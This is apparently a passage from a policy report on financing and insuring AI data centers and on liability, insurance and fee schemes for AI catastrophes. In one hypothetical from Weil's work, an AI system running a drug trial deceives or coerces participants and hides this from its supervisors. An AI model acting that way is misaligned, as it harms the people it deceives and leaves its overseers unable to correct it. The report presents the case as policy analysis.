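| $5bn, conditions not met | Nothing | $5bn | Nothing |

If demand for computing falls, Meta loses the most. The owners can lose much of their investment, while the lenders lose money only if the guarantee fails or has expired. Perera reports that the rating agency S&P thinks the guarantee would cover the debt in most plausible cases.

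A guarantee like this pays out when data centers have lost value, which is also when an AI company is likely to be short of money. Meta is better able than most to pay, because advertising brings in 98% of its revenue. The same guarantee from a company that sold only AI would be worth less.

If the chips become outdated quickly, Meta would also lose more than the lenders, because the venture's $27 billion does not include servers. But new chips can make a building obsolete too. Traditional servers needed 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, and AI servers can need more than 100, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). If the next generation of chips needs different power or cooling, the campus will be worth less to another tenant, and the guarantee may pass that loss to Meta as well.

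Little of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta puts its maximum loss from the venture at $46 billion. This is more than the campus costs to build because Meta could owe both rent and the guarantee. It records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. It also leaves out the venture's debt, saying it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's finances, such as finding new tenants.

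In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a similar deal with BlackRock for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas. Lenders were still willing to finance it, but they wanted a higher return for the risk. The $12.5 billion of debt pays about 7.5%, roughly half a percentage point more than Hyperion's, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*.

### Why one campus strains the insurance market

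Lenders also want insurance on the building. A large campus can cost $20 billion to construct, and chips and other equipment can double that. Swiss Re says lenders ask for limits that cover the full cost of construction, although the largest probable loss is much smaller. A single line at Lloyd's is capped at £200 million, so covering $20 billion would take more than 75 syndicates. Some big insurers will now cover a few billion dollars of one site, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, but none can cover a whole site.

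The largest probable loss is uncertain. A tornado can cross a whole campus, though insurers often assume that one accident will damage only one building. About 40% of American data-center capacity may be in areas where tornadoes are fairly common. Operators also put lithium batteries close to the chips, which adds a fire risk. In a 15-year study by the insurer FM, fires accounted for 10.9% of data-center losses by number but 42.3% by cost. An insurer may also lose more than it expects if it has covered the building, the equipment and the power plant under separate policies.

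Brokers and underwriting agencies have responded by setting up facilities, in which a group of insurers agrees on terms in advance so that a broker doesn't have to start from scratch with each new site. Advanced Technology Assurance (ATA), a London agency, has a $750 million facility backed by more than ten insurers, reinsurers and Lloyd's syndicates. According to Carrier Management, Arch leads on hardware, cargo and terrorism, Munich Re backs cover for cyber risks and technology errors, and SCOR contributes environmental expertise. The aim is to cover in one policy the risks that a developer previously had to insure separately, which left gaps between policies and led to arguments over which insurer should pay.

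Marsh (2026) offers a larger arrangement, which covers up to $2.7 billion for construction projects, and Aon (2026) offers up to $5 billion for construction, property damage and lost business. The biggest packages cover about $8.5 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. The last column of the table below uses the forecast cost of Meta's Louisiana site, which is more than $50 billion according to the Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*.

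| Cover | Highest limit | Share of a $20bn site | Share of a $50bn site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | $0.75bn | 4% | 1.5% |
| Marsh | $2.7bn | 14% | 5% |
| Aon | $5bn | 25% | 10% |
| Largest packages | $8.5bn | 43% | 17% |

A customer can't add these limits together, because the same insurers may back several of them. The owners keep much of the remaining risk, often through captives, which are insurance companies they own. A large company may accept that because losing an entire campus is very unlikely, but a lender to a special-purpose company with only one building has more reason to worry.

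### Ample cover for buildings, little for models

Insurers are nonetheless eager for this business. Aon calls data centres the industry's "biggest ever opportunity", and Swiss Re Institute (2026) expects them to generate $91 billion of premiums in total by 2030. Liability would account for 12% of that, compared with 26% of commercial premiums generally. Aon's programme has a $5 billion limit for the property and a $100 million limit for harm to outsiders in the United States. That liability cover is mainly for the dangers of running a site, such as a fire that spreads to the neighbours. The highest limit from the specialist insurers for harm done by a model is $50 million.

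Insurers are providing billions in cover for buildings, so a general shortage of capital cannot explain the contrast. Missing loss records do not explain much of it either. Insurers have little claims experience with the new campuses, because few are fully operating, but they are offering large limits anyway, though they do at least know how fires spread and what a building costs to replace.

Differences in demand are part of the explanation. Lenders can refuse to release money until a building is insured, but the people a model might injure have no contract that lets them require insurance. Yet if the head of Testudo is right that the largest developers want billions of dollars of liability cover, weak demand is not the main obstacle.

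Accumulation is a better explanation. Suppose an insurer takes $200 million of the risk on each of 50 campuses in different regions. A tornado might cost it $200 million, or a few times that where campuses are close together. If it instead sells $200 million of liability cover to each of 50 companies that use the same model, one defect in that model could cost it $10 billion. Liability claims can also take decades to settle, while the cost of a fire is usually clear within a few years.

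Insurance is scarce even for data centers when a loss is hard to contain and is not physical damage at a known place. A power or software failure, for example, can interrupt service to thousands of customers without damaging anything. The broker Howden calls outages "a huge uninsured gap", and one of its executives found only three insurers in 18 months that had come close to a solution, according to The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*.

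### When an accident and a crash come together

A serious AI accident could damage the finances of everyone expected to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has $50 billion in cash and faces $100 billion of claims. Before the accident, it could have raised the other $50 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of its value. If the accident cuts its value to $100 billion, it has to raise half its value from investors who know the money will go to claimants.

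Lenders could lose money at the same time. If regulators suspended a widely used model or customers abandoned it, developers would need less computing and some would stop renting it. Companies that had borrowed against the chips they rent out would lose income, and lenders who seized the chips would all be selling into a weak market at once, as lenders to the telecoms companies did.

Insurers would face losses on both their policies and their investments. Consider an insurer with $20 billion of investments that expects to pay $15 billion in claims, leaving $5 billion of capital. An AI accident adds $1.5 billion of claims. If $3 billion of the insurer's investments are in AI companies' shares and bonds, and these lose half their value, its capital falls to $2 billion instead of $3.5 billion. It then has to sell less insurance or find new capital while markets are falling.

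Trout and colleagues warn that an accident causing about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Most of the loss in this scenario comes from the reaction to the accident. November's fall in share prices had limited effects, which is somewhat reassuring, but there was no disaster to pay for at the time.

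The crash could also come before an accident. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is concerned that lower expectations for AI could hurt both share prices and companies' ability to carry their debts. A developer that had lost most of its value would have less money to pay for a later accident and, by Shavell's reasoning, less reason to prevent one.

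### Whether the state should guarantee the debt

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could make AI infrastructure cheaper to finance and let companies borrow more against it. She soon added that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other American developers would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected guarantees for the company's data centers, saying taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. But he supported public help for chip factories, which he thought served a national interest.

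Supporters of a guarantee argue that it would speed up construction, which they consider important for competing with China. El Paso's debt pays about 2.9 percentage points more than US government bonds, a difference of roughly $360 million in the first year. A full federal guarantee could remove most of that cost.

Opponents answer that the risk would move to taxpayers. If the government guaranteed $300 billion of AI debt, a crash caused a quarter of it to default, and half of the defaulted amount was recovered, taxpayers would owe $37.5 billion. Lenders would also have less reason to turn down weak projects. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the government was already protecting AI companies through public money and favourable rules. That same month, the Energy Department lent $1 billion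 to restart an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy.

Some people in the industry want a government backstop for liability. After an accident, it would pay the people a model had harmed, whereas a debt guarantee would pay the developer's lenders. After paying the lenders, the government would normally take over their claim on the developer. If the loan was secured, the government would be ahead of the victims in line for the collateral.

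## Proposals for layered cover against AI catastrophes

Most plans for compensating the victims of an AI catastrophe borrow from nuclear power, where insurers pay first and reactor owners share any costs above the insurers' limit. The plans differ over who should be liable, who should have to insure, who should pay once the first insurer reaches its limit, and what kind of event should trigger payment.

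### Making developers liable and insured

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was harmed (such as a power grid). The model's developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, as a nuclear plant's operator is under international treaties. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure it.

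Trout wants the liability cap set well above what the developer could pay on its own. If a developer has $10 billion, bankruptcy already limits its liability to about that much. A $20 billion cap with compulsory insurance for the full amount would double what victims could recover. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful, although this figure is a judgment rather than a calculation.

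Compulsory insurance is also meant to counter a winner's curse among developers. The companies that most underestimate the danger of their models may move fastest and win the market. A premium makes them pay for that danger in advance, whatever they believe about it.

In a later article, from 2025, Trout argues that if the law made thousands of companies carry about $100 million of cover for every sort of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. Trout instead proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion each, for named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. A captive insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement, because it would do little to restrain its owner.

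Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of this cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Probably nobody would sell much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, as reactor owners did, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and every member could use any safety research the mutual paid for.

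A mutual of five developers would need $400 million from each to be able to pay one $2 billion claim on its first day. Like a captive, it brings in outside money only if reinsurers take part of the risk, and Trout and colleagues do not expect reinsurers to supply most of the money.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill relies on liability alone. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property within a year. If several developers had contributed to the AI model involved, each would be liable for the full amount. The bill does not cap liability, but it does not require insurance either, so the victims of a bankrupt developer might recover only what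 it had left.

### Who pays when one developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. American insurers already do something similar through state guaranty funds, which pay the customers of an insurer that fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, using figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Developers would not have to buy insurance, though they might form a mutual insurer to protect themselves.

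Shared liability could make safety research worth paying for. Suppose five developers have $5 billion each, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a $20 billion disaster. A monitoring tool that costs $150 million a year would halve the chance at all five. Under ordinary law, the five can together expect to pay $125 million a year for disasters, so the tool would save them only $62.5 million. Under shared liability, they can expect to pay $500 million a year, so the tool would save them $250 million and they would gain by funding it together. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

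A developer might take less care if its competitors would pay for part of the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that competitors should pay only after the responsible developer has used up its own money. A developer already has little reason to worry about harm beyond its assets, and the scheme would move the cost of that excess harm from victims to competitors, who have some power to prevent it. Friedman accepts that keeping the developer in business may sometimes be better, for instance if it is close to a safety breakthrough. Competitors could then pay earlier and treat the money as a loan.

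Trout and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a hypothetical "coverage tower". Private insurers and the developers themselves would cover the first layers of losses, perhaps with help from catastrophe bonds, and the government would pay for larger losses. In return, the government could set security requirements. It could also run classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons and give insurers summary scores, which private testers could not produce.

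The tower's proportions are only illustrative. CSIS reads it as about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in their text, Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the insurers' layer in the nuclear scheme, and say that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions would strain private markets without exceeding what they could pay.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop now but phase it in after a national database of AI incidents has shown what losses look like. The database would help insurers price ordinary mistakes, but even thousands of reports about wrong refunds would not show how likely a $100 billion disaster is. CSIS also argues that a backstop costs nothing if it never pays out, but developers that count on it may still take less care.

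For large reactors, the federal government no longer guarantees payment above the industry's layer, although both reports describe the nuclear scheme as if it pays there. A layered AI insurance scheme with a guaranteed federal layer would therefore be closer to the nuclear arrangement of 1957 than to today's.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes extending the nuclear insurance model to medical tools and self-driving cars. Accidents involving these technologies are likely to be frequent enough for private insurers to price, so the case for government money is weaker.

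The table compares the designs using a hypothetical accident that causes $30 billion of harm. The developer responsible has $10 billion, four other developers of equal size can pay, and all the required insurance exists. In the tower, as under nuclear law, the developer responsible owes nothing beyond its share of the industry layer.

| Design (payments in $bn) | Insurers or mutual | Developer at fault | Other developers | Government | Victims' unpaid losses |
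|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Trout's 2024 plan, with a fully insured $20bn cap | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trout's 2025 plan, with a $2bn policy and no cap | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Friedman's shared liability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower with layers of $0.5bn and $20bn | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 9.5 | 0 |

Victims recover everything under the tower, but the developer at fault keeps $6 billion that it would lose under strict liability alone. Under the fully insured cap, the developer loses only its premiums, so its care depends on how well the insurer supervises it. If the harm were $300 billion, the government would pay 93% of it under the tower.

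### Ninety-five reactors and five developers

A $20 billion assessment would cost 95 reactors about $210 million each, somewhat more than the current maximum of $166 million. Split among five AI developers, it would cost $4 billion each. If the developer at fault were bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each, whereas if one reactor's share went unpaid, the bill for each of the others would rise by only about $2 million. The contrast between companies is smaller because some own many reactors, and an owner of ten would owe $2.1 billion.

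The largest developers could afford this. $4 billion is 0.4% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, but 20% of the value of one worth $20 billion. Friedman's formula would help by taking revenue into account, though it could make the scheme depend on one or two companies. Suppose the formula assigns five developers 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the risk. If the largest fails and leaves $20 billion unpaid, the second largest owes $10 billion of that.

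The small membership also has an advantage. With equal shares, a developer would pay 20% of the cost of its own accident, whereas the owner of a single reactor pays about 1%. It would also have only four competitors to watch.

The analogy is weakest when several developers fail together. They train their models in similar ways and adopt one another's methods, so they may share a flaw that nobody has noticed. If that flaw caused a $20 billion disaster at each of the five, losses would total $100 billion, with no unaffected developer to help pay. A mutual that covered each for $2 billion would owe $10 billion and could raise more money only from the members making the claims.

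An accident at one developer could reduce the others' income. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A longer suspension across the industry could cut off developers' revenue just when they owed an assessment. Reactor owners can spread their payments over several years because their plants run for decades, but it is hard to know which AI developers will still exist in eight years.

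The worst AI catastrophe may also cost far more than the highest estimate for an American reactor accident, $56.8 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. If five developers split the cost of a disaster that size equally, each would owe $3.2 trillion, which is too much to collect through an assessment.

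### Copied models, criminals and foreign developers

A nuclear reactor stays where its owner built it, but anyone can download and alter an AI model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer can't recall the copies if it later finds a fault, and its insurer can't see how people are using them.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after it released a model's weights, including those caused by altered versions. An insurer would have to price years of use that it could not observe. The bill applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A small company that removed a model's safeguards would therefore owe nothing under the bill, though other laws might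 make it liable. Friedman also warns that fixed size thresholds can go out of date as smaller models become dangerous.

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, a developer could be liable even if a terrorist misused its model. This would give the developer a reason to make misuse difficult, but Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal use. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they are certified by government-authorised private bodies. Victims would then need another source of compensation, since few criminals could pay for a catastrophe.

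Collecting money from developers abroad is also hard. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers any model that people can access from within the state, but a court award is worth little against a company with no assets there. Shipping offers a partial solution. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so the United States and its allies were able to sharply reduce Iran's oil exports in 2012 by cutting off that insurance. A government could similarly bar uninsured models from cloud services and app stores, but people could still download the weights and run them on their own computers.

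### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. Otherwise, it warns, lawsuits over whether an event qualifies could take up the programme's first decade. The Treasury never decided whether the Boston Marathon bombing qualified under the federal terrorism insurance programme, and a bombing is easier to classify than harm spread across thousands of computers.

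If criminals used a model to write software that shut down hospitals over eight months, a backstop limited to model failures might not pay, because the model would have done what its users asked. Officials would also have to decide whether the attacks were one event or dozens.

The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with slow disasters by adding up the harm from all of a developer's models over 12 months. But if three developers' models each caused 50 deaths in separate incidents during a year, none of the developers would reach the threshold of 100 deaths, and the families would have to rely on ordinary law.

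### Objections to compulsory insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards even if they cannot price the difference. Premiums based on crude measures, such as the size of a developer's business, would at least make it more expensive to deploy risky models widely. But charging developers of the same size the same premium would discourage growth without rewarding care.

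Insurers might also lobby to keep developers' liability low. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people push for higher liability, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had influenced them. These replies are less reassuring about a mutual, which the developers would own. OpenAI has already backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

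Governments might also leave safety to insurers and never build expertise of their own. Trout acknowledges this danger but argues that private and public regulation can support each other, as the nuclear industry's own inspectors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. That example is better evidence for adding insurance where a strong regulator already exists than for starting with insurance where there is none.

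Requiring insurance could protect the largest developers from competition, because they could easily afford $200 million a year and a start-up might not. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to how much business a developer does. Trout also argues that banning captives helps smaller companies, because the largest would otherwise insure themselves and leave the rest without a market. A mutual creates a different problem, since established developers could set the terms on which a new competitor bought the required insurance. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the mutual admit any developer that met published standards.

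### What governments have adopted or proposed

The state measures CSIS describes deal mainly with checking AI systems and reporting accidents. Several would use independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to test AI systems against set standards.

| State | Measure | Status by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Licenses up to five verifiers, whose findings count as evidence in lawsuits | Law, with a voluntary pilot from July 2027 |
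| Ohio | Presumes that verified companies are not liable | Bill in committee |
| California | Protects certified systems from some liability | Bill |
| Virginia | Orders a study of the verification model | Adopted in April |
| Illinois | Requires outside audits and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Law |
| New York | Requires outside audits | Law |

Ohio's bill would move liability in the opposite direction from Trout's proposals. A claimant could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had misbehaved intentionally, misled its verifier or hidden a serious risk it found later, so a company that was honest but careless might owe nothing.

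Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being strict. Fathom, the organisation that developed the verification model, paid for CSIS's report.

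US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law in June 2026 that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier every six months. In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two other bills, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make AI developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. Liability is only the first part of a layered scheme, however, because someone must also be able to pay the damages.

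*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators were then discussing requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and limiting some state laws. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Congress had still not passed a federal AI law in October, when Anthropic was promoting its own draft. Under that draft, a judge could block a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

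The administration has sent mixed signals about liability. In March the White House asked Congress to shield developers from state penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should not be exempt from liability, because liability for what they build was the best guarantee of safety.

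According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but it was still unclear what AI legislation they would pursue. Shortly before the election, leading House progressives drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies or their financiers, Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution called for helping harmed Americans instead, which would leave room for a backstop that paid victims directly.

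## How to charge for harm that no one could repay

Layered schemes work only if somebody can still pay after the disaster. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes three kinds of disaster that would make this impossible: one that costs more than the developer and its insurers have, one that stops the courts from working, and one that kills everyone. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments could not pay after an extinction either. Liability for such disasters gives a developer little reason to prevent them, so any financial incentive has to take effect beforehand.

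### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes that the government indemnify AI developers (promise to pay claims against them) and charge them a fee based on how dangerous their models are. Developers could not opt out, and would owe the fee for every training run above a set amount of "effective compute", which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely those disasters are.

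If experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million. A developer that spent $30 million to halve the risk would cut its fee by $50 million, saving $20 million overall. The fee can stay close to the expected harm because a government, unlike an insurer, does not need investors to set aside the $1 trillion. If the disaster is too large even for the government to cover, its promise to pay is worth nothing and the fee is simply a tax. Trout accepts that description and compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity imposes on others.

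Trout criticises the fee that reactor owners paid for federal indemnity because it depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not lower it. The AI fee could have the same defect. Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x", so the answer would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one. The fee would reward care only if the survey covered each developer separately.

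### Paying experts to be honest

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to pay forecasters for accuracy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why this fails for catastrophes. Experts have little use for money after a catastrophe, so they do best by reporting no risk and collecting their pay if no catastrophe occurs.

Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each expert picks an answer and predicts what share of the group will pick each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score for someone who picks answer *j* as

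*score = ln(x<sub>j</sub>/y<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>k</sub> x<sub>k</sub> ln(p<sub>k</sub>/x<sub>k</sub>)*

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the group that picked answer *k*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *j*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the expert's own prediction for answer *k*. The part before the plus sign rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The part after it is zero if the expert's predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

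Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a disaster is above one in 10,000. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25% for yes and 74% for no.

| | Experts who say yes | Experts who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the group | 40% | 60% |
| Share the group predicted | 25% | 74% |
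| Score for the answer | +0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, the experts who see a high risk expect more "yes" answers than the other experts do. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, and the best way to earn a high score is to say what they believe, provided most of the others do the same. But the score rewards honest answers whether or not they are correct, so if most experts share a mistaken belief, the survey results will reflect it.

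Frank and colleagues tested the truth serum on about 3,850 people, who each flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports without the truth serum and 47% with it, compared with the roughly 50% expected if everyone were honest. However, the researchers told participants only that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness and that high scorers would get a bonus, so the warning alone may have caused the improvement. Lehmann's review finds that most tests of the method have this limitation, and concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too weak to recommend using them in policy yet.

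Collusion is another weakness. If everyone in the example agreed to swap yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, their scores would stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that for a large class of such methods, honest answers can't earn more on average than the best scheme of this kind. In an experiment with a simpler relative of the truth serum, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less honest than people who received a flat fee. That game was unusually easy to exploit, since the players repeated it many times and could see what each combination of answers would pay.

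Trout would fine colluders, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. But even one developer acting alone has a reason to lie. If the fee is $100 million and the developer is one of 100 respondents whose estimates the agency averages, reporting zero risk could save it about $1 million. The reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Trout also proposes ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer would then gain nothing by understating its own risk, but it could still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating theirs.

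Independent experts may also care about the result. Some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, and both groups would know that their answers affect the fee. The mechanisms that Lehmann reviews assume that respondents care only about their reward.

Honest experts can disagree so much that the fee depends mainly on how the agency combines their answers. Suppose 51 experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in a million, and 50 put it at one in 1,000. The fee would be $1 million using the median estimate and about $500 million using the average. A government that wanted to help its AI industry could choose the median, appoint more optimistic experts or lower its estimate of the damage. It could do the opposite if it wanted revenue. No one could tell from the annual results that a fee was far too low, because most years would pass without a disaster whichever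 estimate was right.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout wants to spend some of the fees on the safety research that competing developers tend to underfund. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money according to a rule called quadratic funding, from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. The project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

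*F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

| Contributions to one project | Project receives | Government adds |
|---|---|---|
| One of $4m | $4m | Nothing |
| Two of $1m | $4m | $2m |
| Four of $1m | $16m | $12m |

To see why the rule favours shared projects, suppose four developers would each gain 25 cents from every extra dollar of research. Together they gain a full dollar, so the research is just worth its cost, but none would pay for it alone. Under the rule, once each has given $1 million, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $4 to the project. The $4 of research is worth about $1 to that developer, so contributing becomes worthwhile.

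*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that the matching money needed grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors. Ten contributions of $1 million would require $90 million from the government. The rule is also open to fraud. A developer could turn $4 million into $16 million by secretly splitting it among four supposedly separate donors. Four real developers could achieve much the same by agreeing that each will give $1 million to each of their four favourite projects. Trout acknowledges that the rule needs defences against both fraud and this kind of collusion.

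Developers would choose research that lowered their fees. If the survey measured danger well, that research would also make the public safer. If it didn't, developers might save more by funding work that reassured the experts.

### Damages for a near miss

Weil would charge the developer only after a smaller accident. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's harm, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil wants them to add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

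*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Participants fall ill and sue. The system's serious flaw happened to appear in a drug trial, but its developer could not have been sure beforehand that the flaw would not cause worse harm.

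A court would need to estimate the catastrophic risk the developer took. Weil suggests starting with tests of the model. Suppose they indicate a 10% chance that the model is capable of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a 0.1% chance that it would do so if capable. The combined chance is 0.01%, so the expected harm is $100 million. Adding up such figures for every disaster the tests cover gives a minimum, because nobody can test for a danger they have not thought of.

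The damages have to be much larger than $100 million, because the developer will pay them only if a smaller accident happens. If the chance of a smaller accident is 1%, damages of $10 billion give the developer an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil gives a formula for dividing the damages among claimants in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

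*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)*

*S* is one claimant's punitive damages, and *N* is the expected catastrophic harm, here $100 million. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the claimant's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to compensate. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening, and each of 100 participants would lose $100,000 in it. *C<sub>T</sub>* is then 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Leaving aside the last part of the formula, each participant receives $100 million, which adds up to the required $10 billion.

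But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C<sub>T</sub>* from the harm a system has actually done. That estimate would be $10 million, which would cut the total award to $100 million and the developer's expected cost to $1 million. Weil's worked example has the same problem. It divides the $2 billion expected harm from a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe among 100 participants, without allowing for the chance that no smaller accident happens. The award would therefore provide full deterrence only if the smaller accident were certain.

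The last part of the formula reflects how far precautions against the smaller accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of harm like the claimant's also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this value across all compensable accidents. A deceptive drug trial would therefore lead to higher damages than a mistaken refund. Without this adjustment, a developer might prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

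### Whether courts could impose the damages and firms could pay them

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove against a developer that had tried to be careful. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensatory ones, and in the example the ratio is 1,000 to one. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, says that courts have never based punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not happen, and that such damages are more likely to come through new legislation. With a law in place, developers could also know before the first accident what they would owe, although damages this large might still face a constitutional challenge.

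Trout doubts that courts could estimate such remote risks consistently, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. Weil thinks juries' mistakes don't weaken the incentive as long as they err equally in both directions.

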